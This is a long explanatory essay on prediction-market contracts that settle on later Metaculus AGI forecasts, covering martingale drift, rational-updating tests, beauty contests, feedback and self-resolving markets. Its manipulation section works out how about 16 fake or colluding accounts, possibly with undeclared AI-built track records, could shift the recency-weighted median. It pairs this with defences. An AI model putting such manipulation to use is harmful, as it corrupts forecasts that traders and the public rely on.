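The martingale property also limits the chance that a forecast will rise sharply. A rational probability that starts at p has at most a p/b chance of ever reaching a higher level b, since otherwise its expected value would exceed p. The Manifold contract on a tripling of Metaculus odds was priced at 77%. That would have been too high for a forecast that started at 50%, which has at most a 67% chance of ever tripling its odds if it is rational. For a forecast that starts at 96%, the limit is 97%, so the price needn't mean that traders expected a shock.

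The rule applies to probabilities, not odds. If a 40% probability is equally likely to rise to 60% or fall to 20%, the odds go from 0.67 to either 1.5 or 0.25, which average 0.875. A contract that paid in proportion to the odds would therefore be worth more than the current odds, even if everyone expected the probability to stay the same on average.

### A median date drifts later

Metaculus publishes its AGI forecasts as median dates. The law of iterated expectations applies to averages of outcomes, not to medians, so it does not cover a contract that settles on the published date.

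Take the constant yearly chance again, with a median five years away. The chance of going t years without AGI is then 2^(−t/5). AGI comes within two years with probability 1 − 2^(−0.4), or 24%. If it hasn't come by then, the future looks just as it did at the start, so the median is again five years away, in year seven. If it has come, the contract settles on the actual date of arrival, which averages just under one year from the start. The expected settlement is

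0.24 × 0.95 + 0.76 × 7 ≈ 5.5 years.

A trader who assumed that today's median of 5 years was the fair price for the later median would be off by half a year. Today's mean arrival time, however, is the fair price for the later mean. It is 7.2 years today, and after two years it will be either the actual arrival time, if AGI has arrived, or 9.2 years, if it hasn't. Weighted by probability, these outcomes again average 7.2.

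The drift grows with the wait:

| Years until the reading | Chance that AGI has arrived | Median if it has not | Expected settlement on the median | Expected settlement on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | Year 6 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 24% | Year 7 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 50% | Year 10 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 75% | Year 15 | 6.7 | 7.2 |

These figures assume that forecasters know the yearly chance of AGI. If they are unsure of it, each year without AGI also suggests that the chance is lower than they thought. Epoch AI describes a forecasting framework that works this way, treating each calendar year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The simplest rule of this kind is Laplace's rule of succession. Under it, if the median wait is five years, it grows to seven after two years without AGI. Over those two years, the median date moves four years later, from year five to year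 nine. The mean date can't be used to measure this slip because the rule puts so much probability on very late dates that the mean is infinite.

The medians for two successive steps don't necessarily add up to the median for completing both, as a commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* points out. Late in 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was September 2027, and the median gap between that system and the first superintelligence was 28.1 months. Adding the two gives January 2030, but that may not be the median date for superintelligence. For example, if two successive steps each have a constant yearly chance of being completed and a median of five years, the median for completing both is about 12 years, not ten.

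A drafter should use the probability of arrival before a fixed day, which is a martingale and which anyone can read off the forecast's published curve. To make the payout depend on the arrival date, the drafter can set a payment for every possible date and average those payments over the whole forecast. The previous section's example paid ten cents for each year by which the median precedes 2040. The new version would average payments of ten cents for each year by which AGI precedes 2040, up to $1. If the forecast were split evenly between the start of 2035 and some time after 2040, the contract would pay 25 cents, the average of 50 cents and nothing.

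Paying on the mean date would be fair in principle, but a few users could shift the mean a long way by changing their views about the 23rd century. Late in 2024, the forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* put 2.7% of its probability beyond 2199, and that tail alone adds at least 4.7 years to the mean. A payment that stops at 2040 avoids this problem.

### How much of the uncertainty a later forecast settles

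A contract can be right on average and still depend very little on whether AGI arrives. Variance can measure this dependence. An event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. At 40%, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the forecast then moves to 60% or 20% with equal chance, it changes by 0.2 either way, so the variance of the forecast is 0.2² = 0.04, one sixth of 0.24. The other five sixths remain after the move, because the event's variance is then 0.24 at 60% or 0.16 at 20%, an average of 0.20.

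The share of uncertainty settled, here one sixth, also determines what a well-informed trader can earn. The trader in the earlier example puts the chance of AGI at 70% when the settling forecast is 40%. By the public's estimate, the chance of good news is 75% if AGI will arrive in time and 33% if it won't. The trader therefore expects good news with a probability of 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.33, or 62.5%, and an average later forecast of 45%. That is a rise of five points, or one sixth of the 30-point gap between the public's forecast and the trader's.

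This is true in general. If the trader's knowledge is only about whether AGI will arrive, and gives no separate clue about the news on the way, others close a share of the gap that equals the share of uncertainty settled. The previous section treated that share as a free assumption. It now has a source, and some plausible values for it are low:

| Forecast after two years, with equal chances | Share of uncertainty settled | Forecast expected by a trader who believes 70% | Return per year on a proportional contract |
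|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or 35% | 1% | 40.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% or 30% | 4% | 41.3% | 1.6% |
| 60% or 20% | 17% | 45% | 6.1% |
| 80% or 0% | 67% | 60% | 22.5% |

A contract that settles on a later forecast is better than one that settles on the outcome only if the later forecast resolves more than about 27% of the uncertainty. For that to happen, the forecast would typically have to move about 25 points up or down.

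Traders can't profit from knowledge that will still be secret when the forecast is read. Suppose the trader's 70% comes from learning that several governments have secretly agreed to fund an enormous AI project from 2031. If no sign of the agreement will be public by the end of 2028, the forecast on that day will still average 40%, and the contract is worth 40 cents to the trader, as it is to everyone else. By contrast, an employee who knows that a strong model is due for release next month can profit from knowing it, because the forecast will have taken the model fully into account by 2028. The price of a later-forecast contract therefore reflects knowledge that will be public by the reading date, and traders have no reason to trade on any other knowledge.

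In the earlier example of a constant yearly chance of AGI and a five-year deadline, a forecast read after two years resolves 32% of the uncertainty. All of that comes from the possibility that AGI has already arrived, because if it hasn't, everyone knew in advance that the forecast would be 34%. A contract that settles on a later forecast provides information beyond this only if evidence that AGI is approaching appears before AGI does.

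### A test for rational movement

Rational forecasts follow rules, so we can check real ones without knowing what the right forecast would have been. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), the variance used above. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, because a rational forecaster changes a forecast only after learning something.

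In their example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability that both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. Half the time, the first toss is tails and the forecast falls to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. The other half of the time, the first toss is heads and the forecast rises to 50%, then goes to either 100% or zero. The total movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 either way. The average movement is therefore 3/16, equal to the starting uncertainty.

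The proof uses only the martingale property. When a forecast goes from p to p′, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). The average of p − p′ is zero whatever p is, so the average of the product is also zero. The formula also shows that a forecaster moves too much if forecasts above 50% tend to fall and forecasts below 50% tend to rise. If a settling forecast with this fault stood at 10%, its expected later value would be above 10%, and the price of a proportional contract would overstate the chance of AGI.

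Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others. For sports events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, price movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. This is encouraging for markets, but AGI forecasters may wait decades for a clear result, which sports bettors get within hours.

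*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) concludes from experiments and from betting and financial market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. AGI forecasters get weak evidence all the time, from product launches, benchmark scores and interviews, but strong evidence only occasionally. If they react in the same way, the forecast on any single day will include some overreaction to that month's news, and a forecast made soon after a real breakthrough may not yet reflect its full effect.

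A single forecast has to move a lot before the test can reject it. For a question that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecast's total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, and they suspect that the true limit is nearer 1.31. Reaching 1.31 would take 33 jumps of 20 percentage points each. There is no similar lower limit, because a rational forecast can reach certainty in tiny steps. For a series of expected values, such as expected dates, there is no limit in either direction. Repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 are very odd if the answer must be 0 or 1, but ordinary if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000.

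### The Metaculus AGI dates since 2020

The best-known AGI forecasts are a series of dates. The Decoder's 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports the forecasts from early 2020, from 2023 and from about a year before that. Astral Codex Ten recorded the February 2021 forecast, and Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) recorded the one from April 2022. The rest come from Metaculus itself.

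| When read | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Question not yet open |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Around the end of 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
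| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The most recent median for general AI is 15 April 2030, on Metaculus, from about 1,900 forecasters.

The swings were widest in the first years. The median for weakly general AI had fallen to 2032 by August 2020, climbed to 2047 by October 2021, and dropped to 2036 six months later. Leong attributed the last drop to recent research papers and took it as a reason to speed up work on AI alignment. But the number of forecasters had also jumped by about a fifth within a few days. The Decoder reports that the question grew from about 20 forecasters to 747 in its first three years. When a crowd grows that fast, its median can move a long way without anyone changing their mind. The martingale property, however, describes the forecasts of the same forecaster, or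 the same pool of knowledge, over time.

A large change in a median date can also be a modest change in probability. In February 2021, the forecast for weakly general AI gave a 25% chance of arrival before 2029. By 2023, the median was January 2026, so the chance of arrival before 2029 was more than half. The median had moved ten years earlier, but that probability had only slightly more than doubled. By the p/b rule, a rational forecast of 25% has at most a one-in-two chance of ever reaching 50%. The move was large but consistent with forecasters responding sensibly to a surprising run of language models.

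Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, the weakly general median moved almost exactly as a constant yearly chance of arrival would predict. At the end of 2024, Metaculus gave a median of 11 December 2026, nearly two years away. About 18 months later, the median had slipped by 18 months to 23 June 2028, again two years away. The original forecast gave only about a 40% chance that the system would arrive by June 2026, so a slip of this kind was the likelier result and doesn't show that forecasters kept making the same mistake. Someone who had bet at even odds that the median would stay before 2027 would have lost money on the drift alone.

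In the general AI series, the opposite happened, and the median barely changed despite news. It was 4 April 2030 in early 2025 and is 15 April 2030 now. With nearly two years gone and no AGI, the date would normally have slipped by about two years, so it stayed in place only because forecasters saw evidence for earlier AGI. The median also moved in between, reaching June 2033 in October 2025 before it came back.

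That detour can be put in terms of probability. Drawing straight lines between the published quartiles gives rough chances of general AI before April 2030:

- about 40% in late 2024;
- 50% in early 2025;
- 33% in October 2025;
- 32% in June 2026;
- 44% later in 2026, and 50% at the latest reading.

The squared changes add up to 0.057. Uncertainty meanwhile rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25, so by Augenblick and Rabin's measure forecasters moved a good deal and ended up no surer. A long series of such episodes would point to excess movement, but a single one is weak evidence. Rejecting rational updating would take a total of at least 1.31, and a forecaster at 40% should expect a total movement of 0.24 before the answer is known. The true movement is higher than 0.057, because the six readings miss any changes between them.

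Tests on many Metaculus questions have found little predictable drift. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that, overall, a rise on one day made a rise on the next less likely, probably because forecasts on small questions are noisy and tend to bounce back. The questions with the most predictions showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 from one day to the next, but it vanished over two days. A March 2023 check compared movement with uncertainty on 5,335 questions, 199 of them on AI. Movement was about 25% too high for rational updating overall and about 50% too high on AI questions, but either excess could be due to chance.

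This doesn't rule out slower drift, which would matter to a trader in AGI contracts. A forecast could show no momentum from day to day and still adjust too slowly to a trend over several years. There is some recent evidence of this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. The Metaculus median for general AI moved to later dates during part of those 18 months, and most of the correction came in the second half of 2026.

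Such a record is hard to distinguish from bad luck. Rational forecasters are sometimes surprised in the same direction several times in a row. Forecasts about AI also all respond to the same events, so 50 forecasts that underestimated progress over the same 18 months are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. The AGI forecasts form a single series whose outcome is still unknown. It has gone down, up, down, up and down again since 2020, and a trader who bet on any one of those trends continuing would eventually have lost. A fair test would need many separate technologies, each with a long record of forecasts and a known date of arrival.

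## When traders bet on opinion instead of AGI

A trader in a later-forecast contract makes money by correctly predicting what the forecasters will say, whether or not the forecasters are right about AGI. The previous section showed that this makes no difference to the average payout if the forecasters know everything the traders know and update rationally. In practice, traders and forecasters often know different things, and each group can influence the other.

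### Beauty contests and resale

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper beauty contest. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and whoever comes closest to the average choice wins. A reader who wants to win ignores their own taste and guesses what the others will choose, knowing that the others are doing the same. Keynes wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 in three months.

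The same is true of a proportional contract on a later forecast. Suppose the contract trades at $0.40. A trader puts the chance of AGI at 70% but expects gloomy news to lower the forecast to 35% by the reading date. That trader should buy No for $0.60 and expect to collect $0.65. The contract pays only on what the crowd thinks, whereas a shareholder who disagrees with the crowd can keep the shares and collect the dividends.

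The chance to resell can also push a price above what anyone thinks the asset is worth. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) gives an example in which two groups of investors have the same information about a share but disagree about how likely it is to pay dividends. After a period without a dividend, one group would pay 1.33 to own the share forever and the other would pay 1.45, but the price is 1.85. The first group buys because it thinks a dividend is likely soon and knows that the second group will then pay more than the first group thinks the share is worth.

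A similar example is easy to construct for AGI. Two groups of traders both put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 40%, and both think that progress next year is equally likely to be fast or slow. They disagree about how much next year will matter:

| | Chance of AGI after a fast year | After a slow year | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Group B | 50% | 30% | 40% |

If traders could only buy Yes, group A would pay $0.70 for it after a fast year and group B would pay $0.30 after a slow one. Anyone who plans to sell to the higher bidder should therefore pay up to $0.50 today, even though everyone agrees the chance is 40%.

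Harrison and Kreps stress that this depends on a ban on short selling (betting that a price will fall). Prediction markets have no such ban, because pessimists can buy No. The same reasoning would put No at $0.70 in the example, so Yes and No would together cost $1.20. Because the pair always pays exactly $1, traders would sell both until their prices added up to $1.

The premium can survive where buying No takes too much money. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a post by a developer of the play-money platform PlayMoney, points out that when Yes trades at 2%, No buyers need about 50 times as much capital as Yes buyers. Resale is therefore most likely to inflate very cheap contracts, such as one on AGI arriving next year or one on a later forecast falling in an extreme range.

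### How rounds of guessing dilute the evidence

Prices can also go wrong when everyone is rational and starts from the same beliefs, as Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, show. Suppose people are trying to estimate a number θ, such as the score that the best AI system will get on a broad test of cognitive work at the start of 2036. Everyone sees a public estimate y with precision a, where precision is one divided by the variance. Each person i also has a private signal xᵢ, which equals θ plus an independent error and has precision b. If all the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate weights each signal by its precision:

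Eᵢ(θ) = (1 − w)y + w·xᵢ, where w = b/(a + b).

Averaging over many people cancels their private errors, so the average opinion is (1 − w)y + wθ, where y is the public estimate and θ is the truth.

Now suppose person i has to guess the average opinion instead of θ. They know y exactly, but they have to use their own estimate in place of θ, which gives

(1 − w)y + w[(1 − w)y + w·xᵢ] = (1 − w²)y + w²·xᵢ.

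The truth has a weight of w² in the average of these guesses. Each further round of guessing about opinion multiplies that weight by w, so after k rounds it is wᵏ, or (b/(a + b))ᵏ. If the public and private signals are equally precise, the weight is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two and 1/32 after five.

People rely more on the public estimate, y, because an error in it affects everyone's opinion, so y helps predict what others think even when it is wrong about θ. The law of iterated expectations still holds for each person's expectations, but when people know different things, it fails for their average expectation.

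When yearly markets form a chain, with each settling on the price in the next, every link adds another round of betting on what later traders will think. The next table shows five such markets, the last of which settles on the test score itself. Public evidence points to a score of 40, but the true score will be 80.

| Market | Rounds of guessing | Price if w = 1/2 | Price if w = 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
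| Fifth (last) | 1 | 60.0 | 72.0 |
| Fourth | 2 | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| Third | 3 | 45.0 | 60.5 |
| Second | 4 | 42.5 | 56.4 |
| First | 5 | 41.3 | 53.1 |

If private and public evidence are equally precise, the first market's price hardly differs from the public estimate. Even if private evidence is four times as precise, the price moves only about a third of the way from the public estimate to the truth. A single contract on a later Metaculus forecast involves two rounds of estimation, because traders are estimating the forecasters' average opinion.

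These figures are too pessimistic for most real markets, partly because they assume that nobody learns between markets. In Allen and colleagues' full model, new traders arrive at each date with fresh private signals and can also learn from past prices. The average price then moves towards the truth in steps, although it stays further from the truth than average opinion until the last date. The simple formula describes the extreme case in which traders are so afraid of risk that their bets reveal nothing. If traders didn't mind risk at all, they would bet so heavily on their private evidence that the price would reveal the truth. Private evidence, such as an employee's knowledge of an unreleased model, also tends to become public in time.

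The model also assumes that traders are short-lived, meaning they buy at one date and must sell at the next. Allen and colleagues compare this with a two-period market whose traders stay to the end. When prices are very noisy, the truth has a weight of b/(a + b) in that market's first price, the same as in its last, so the extra round of trading doesn't reduce the weight. They also cite simulations by Philippe Bacchetta and Eric van Wincoop suggesting that the difference between short-lived and long-lived traders may not be very large.

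A link in a proportional chain pays exactly what a trader would get by reselling at the next price, so someone who plans to trade in every link is in much the same position as a long-lived trader in an ordinary market. But chains are meant to attract people who don't want to wait for the end, so the assumption of short-lived traders probably fits a chain better than it fits most markets.

*Beauty Contests Under Private Information and Diverse Beliefs* argues against using private information in models, because nobody can observe it and so a model can use it to prove anything. It also argues that there is no good reason to assume traders have private information about things like the profits of the whole stock market. They may just interpret the same facts differently. That seems true of most disagreement about AGI, since people read the same papers and benchmark results and still differ by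 decades. Employees of AI companies are an exception, but there are few of them. For everyone else, the example with groups A and B is probably the better guide, and the weights in the table shouldn't be taken literally.

### Forecasts that confirm themselves

Forecasters can see the price of a contract on their own future forecast, and they may treat it as evidence. Suppose that they would put the chance of AGI at E on the other evidence alone, but they move a fraction h of the way towards the contract's price P. The settling forecast is then

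F = (1 − h)E + hP.

If the other evidence supports 40% but traders have mistakenly pushed the price to 60%, an h of one half produces a forecast of 50%. Compared with that forecast, the price appears to be off by 10 points, when it is actually off by 20.

Feedback also makes the mistake less profitable to correct. A trader who notices it and buys No for $0.40 would collect $0.60 without feedback, $0.50 if h is one half, and $0.42 if h is 0.9. If h is 1, the forecasters copy the price, so the forecast matches whatever price traders set. Feedback doesn't create an error by itself, though. If traders know E and correctly predict the forecast, then P = F, and the equation gives P = E for any h below 1.

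This problem came up in 2020, when a Metaculus moderator offered to write forecasting questions for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. One member asked whether the movement would consider AI risk less pressing in 2030 than it did then. If members could predict their better-informed future views, they could adopt them early. Another member warned that people might move towards the predicted view only because someone had predicted it. They might then see opinion moving as forecast and trust the forecast even more.

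Participants in the discussion suggested several remedies. Questions could be about the state of AI instead of opinions about it, or about behavior that reflects opinion, such as how the movement's funds would divide their grants. They could also be about the future views of a few respected researchers, whom the forecast was less likely to influence. The member who had raised the problem saw a drawback in asking only about specific events, because an overall opinion can reflect considerations that nobody thought to write a question about. The moderator put aside a plan to ask about future survey results. For an AGI contract, the closest equivalent would be to base settlement on a panel of forecasters who agree not to look at the price.

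*How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* found little evidence of herding among Metaculus users, and none that it grows as more people forecast, although users do like to pick the existing median. Metaculus also hides the community prediction when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence the rest. But users might respond differently to a price with money behind it than to each other's forecasts.

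A large experiment suggests that people respond to prices, even arbitrary ones. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly raised each market's price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone. This created a gap of about ten points between the raised and lowered prices. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and, in markets that had not yet settled, 5.9 after 60 days. A smaller experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

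Rasooly and Rozzi attribute part of this persistence to traders learning from the price. Their model implies that a price should be harder to shift when traders can see another estimate. As predicted, prices recovered more in markets whose question was also on Metaculus. Prices also recovered more in markets with many traders, so some of the persistence may just reflect a lack of attention.

In an earlier experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, large bets on horse races stopped affecting the odds within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled the bets before the race. Also, unlike traders in an AGI market, racing bettors have seen many similar events and find out the result quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets due to settle after 2025, which they thought might be relatively easy to manipulate.

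### Manipulating the settling forecast

Someone who holds a later-forecast contract can also try to change the forecast. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the Metaculus median for general AI is earlier than 1 January 2032, and that 40% of the question's roughly 1,900 forecasters favor an earlier date and 60% a later one. If every forecast counted equally, a trader who wanted Yes to win would need 381 new accounts to raise the early side from 760 forecasters to 1,141, one more than the 1,140 on the late side.

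The recency weighting makes the job much easier. A rule of thumb is that if n people have forecast on a question, about √n new forecasts can change the result substantially. For this question, √n is about 44. One weighting that fits the rule gives the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, a weight proportional to e^√n. The newest 44 of 1,900 forecasts then carry about 40% of the total weight, and the trader needs only 16 accounts:

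| Existing weight already on the trader's side | Accounts needed if all forecasts count equally | Accounts needed with this weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 191 | 9 |
| 40% | 381 | 16 |
| 30% | 761 | 29 |

The fake forecasts would lose weight as genuine users updated theirs. But Metaculus lets users reaffirm a forecast without changing it, so the fake accounts could probably keep theirs among the most recent.

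Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the trader can bet. Suppose each convincing account costs $50 in time and effort, so 16 accounts cost $800. If Yes trades at $0.40, the trader gains $0.60 per contract and breaks even at about 1,330 contracts, a stake of about $530. If there is a 50% chance that the operator will notice and keep the stake, the expected gain falls to $0.10 per contract, and the trader needs 8,000 contracts, a stake of $3,200, to break even. The Manifold contracts described earlier are too small to justify the effort, but a successful real-money contract would be large enough.

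The main protection against manipulation in an ordinary market is that other traders can profit by pushing the price back. Nobody can do this on Metaculus. A median in which every user has one vote limits the effect of extreme forecasts, as *Metaculus and medians* explains, but users can't bet more when they are more confident, so an expert who is certain that the median is wrong can add only one forecast to correct it.

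The trader may not need fake accounts. Sixteen Metaculus users who own the contract could skew their own forecasts to profit from it. This would hurt their scores only when the AGI question resolved, which might be decades later.

Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters a competition through several accounts and voids all their entries. This penalty deters people who want the prize, but matters little to someone who profits from a contract on another site. Requiring a good track record would make fake accounts harder to set up, though less so than it once did. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, AI systems now forecast almost as accurately as the Metaculus community, so a manipulator could use software to build up the record. The default exclusion of bots wouldn't prevent this, because a manipulator wouldn't declare them.

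Settling on the price in a small market would be even riskier. Rasooly and Rozzi studied only markets where moving the price five points cost at most 200 mana. For most of the experiment, a Manifold user could convert that much mana into a $2 charitable donation.

The easiest defense is to average the forecast over a month, as the draft contract does. Sixteen accounts that appear on the last day then have almost no effect, and the operator has time to notice accounts that stay for the month. The operator could also count only accounts that existed before the contract opened, but this would ignore well-informed people who join later.

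Another defense is to settle on the median of three sources, such as Metaculus, a market price and a survey of researchers, so that a manipulator has to move two of them. This works less well if one source follows another. Manifold prices recover faster when the same question is on Metaculus, so Manifold traders probably look at the Metaculus forecast. A manipulator who moved Metaculus might therefore move Manifold too. A survey is harder to influence in this way.

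Contracts that pay based on whether a forecast passes a threshold or falls within a range magnify the reward for manipulation. If manipulation raises the forecast probability from 48% to 51%, a contract that pays in proportion to the forecast pays three cents more, while one with a threshold at 50% pays a dollar more. An operator who uses thresholds or ranges should therefore limit how many contracts one person can own.

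### Markets that trade only opinion

Manifold users have created markets that never settle, called "stonks". *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* compares them to Keynes's beauty contest and to meme stocks, because the only reliable way to make money is to guess what other traders will do next. A market can also become a stonk by accident. The post's example is Manifold's market on whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. It may be impossible to prove that the virus didn't come from one, so the market might never settle, and its price reacts strongly to the opinions of a few prominent traders.

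Markets on human extinction also have the problem that nobody can collect on Yes. The same post describes a Manifold market that gave AI a 30% chance of wiping out humanity before 2030, and attributes the high price to the cost of tying up money for years. A trader who believes the 30% figure and cares only about winnings they can spend should still buy No at $0.70, because No pays $1 in every future in which the trader is alive. Over five years, that is a safe return of 7.4% a year. The price therefore depends on what else traders could do with their money, on their hopes of reselling, and on how much they will pay to express an opinion. When Kendiukhov listed several such markets on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that many of them were really polls weighted by mana.

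One of the listed markets avoids the problem by paying out based on an opinion. It resolves Yes if Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that AI will kill everyone, claims to be more than 50% sure that this will happen within a year of the claim. Traders who bet Yes could collect while still alive, but they would be betting on what Yudkowsky will say.

In Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060*, 56 people bet on what would have contributed to humanity's survival. The market closed after a short trading period, and everyone got their mana back. If humanity survives until 2060, a moderator is supposed to put the mana back into the market, have experts grade each answer from 0 to 100, and pay out on those grades. This avoids tying up mana, but traders lose nothing for being wrong in the meantime. A commenter preferred a market that stays open, because prices would move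 as AI developed and traders would gain or lose along the way. The market's creator was not sure afterwards that it had produced much insight.

A contract that settles on the Metaculus median is better than any of these markets because it settles, and either side can collect. Metaculus forecasters also respond to evidence about AI, whereas a stonk's price may depend only on what other traders do.

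### Why share prices still carry information

Share prices contain a lot of information about companies, even though most people who buy shares also hope to sell them to someone else. Opinion about a company responds to its earnings, so anyone who can predict the earnings can predict the opinion. If opinion about AGI responds to progress in AI, a trader who understands AI has the same kind of advantage. Keynes accepted that speculators may do no harm as long as enough investors care about what a business will earn over its whole life, but he worried about markets that speculators dominate.

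Allen and colleagues' model is consistent with this, because guessing about opinion reduces the weight of private evidence in the price but doesn't eliminate it. In the table above, the first market's price is 41.25 when both kinds of signal are equally precise. A reader who knew that the public estimate was 40 and that the truth had a weight of 1/32 could multiply the difference of 1.25 by 32 and add the result to 40 to recover the true score of 80. But an error of one point in the price would become an error of 32 points in the answer, compared with only four points if there were two rounds. A contract that settles on a forecast in two years is therefore much more useful than a long chain, even if traders in both are thinking about opinion.

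Shares have two advantages over a later-forecast contract: companies report their earnings every few months, and a patient investor can collect dividends whatever other people think. An operator could offer patient traders something similar by running an outcome contract on AGI alongside the later-forecast contract. If the outcome contract traded at $0.40 and a proportional contract on the later forecast at $0.60, a trader who thought forecasters would soon overestimate the chance of AGI could buy Yes on the forecast and No on the outcome. The gap would be a useful warning to readers, although some of it might come from the long wait or from the fear that money will be worthless after AGI.

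Keynes considered the more drastic remedy of making investments as permanent as marriage, so that buyers would have to think about the long term. He saw that this would also put people off investing, because they are more willing to take a risk if they believe they can sell. A ban on reselling outcome contracts would have the same drawback in a market that already struggles to attract traders.

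## Paying forecasters without waiting for the outcome

Most of the contracts described so far settle on something outside the market, either the arrival of AGI or a forecast published elsewhere. Some designs use neither and pay forecasters according to what other participants in the same scheme say. These designs could pay out within weeks on a question that may stay open for decades. The difficulty is making honest forecasting more profitable than copying, hedging or lying when nobody will check the answer.

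### Settling a market on its own price

The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed self-resolving markets in his 2007 book *Predictocracy*. In the simplest version, trading stops at some point and each Yes contract pays the closing price, so nobody has to establish any facts. If Yes closes at $0.55, someone who bought a contract at $0.40 gains $0.15.

*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) argues that this kind of market needn't become a pure beauty contest, although it looks like one. The paper builds on Abramowicz's idea that traders in such a market are trying to coordinate. To predict where other people will push the price, a trader needs a clue that everyone else will also notice, and the only clue they are all sure to share is the question itself. So they answer it as well as they can and expect everyone else to do the same. The paper calls this the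 face value hypothesis.

In *Predictocracy (part 2)* (2008), Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, called the proposal "bizarre" and its openness to manipulation a "probably fatal flaw". He explained the problem more fully in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), writing that nothing reliably rewards other traders for undoing a manipulator's trades.

Suppose traders put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 40%, and a manipulator pushes the price of Yes up to $0.70. If the contract settles on the outcome, a trader can buy No for $0.30 and expect to collect $0.60, whatever the manipulator does next. If it settles on the market's own price, No pays only $0.30 unless the price of Yes falls. The trader then profits only if other traders also push the price down, and each of them is just as unsure that the others will.

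Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams ran an experiment in 2017 with six people, four of them students. In each of ten rounds, the researchers filled a virtual urn with black and white balls and split the participants at random into two markets of three. Participants in both markets traded on the chance of drawing a black ball. One market settled on the true share of black balls and the other on its own closing price. Traders received the result of a new draw every minute. After the fifth draw, the markets closed at a random moment, so nobody could win by placing a large bet in the last second.

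The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, against 0.033 for the ordinary ones. These correspond to typical errors of 11 and 18 percentage points. Nearly all of the difference came from one round, in which 28% of the balls were black. The self-resolving market closed at 24% and the ordinary one at 72%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 for the self-resolving markets and 0.014 for the ordinary ones.

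Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that twenty markets are too few for a statistical test. Only four of the six participants could clearly explain how the two kinds of market paid. The instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability, which may have encouraged people to answer the question literally. A follow-up, Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets*, again found the two kinds of market almost equally accurate.

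These results show that self-resolving markets don't have to drift away from the facts. But nobody in the 2017 experiment had a reason to manipulate the price, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suspect that the slightest sign of manipulation might destroy the habit of taking the question at face value. The hypothesis is also less convincing for AGI than for an urn. Most traders in an AGI market know the Metaculus median as well as the wording of the question, and they could coordinate on that number without thinking about AGI.

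### Scoring each forecast against the last one

A more careful design comes from Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, adds their own knowledge, and reports a probability once.
2. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
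3. When it ends, the last person to report becomes the reference forecaster, whose report stands in for the unknown truth.
4. The market pays each earlier forecaster according to how far their report improved on the one before it, judged against the final report. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

If the previous report was p, the new report is q and the final report is r, the payment is

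r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

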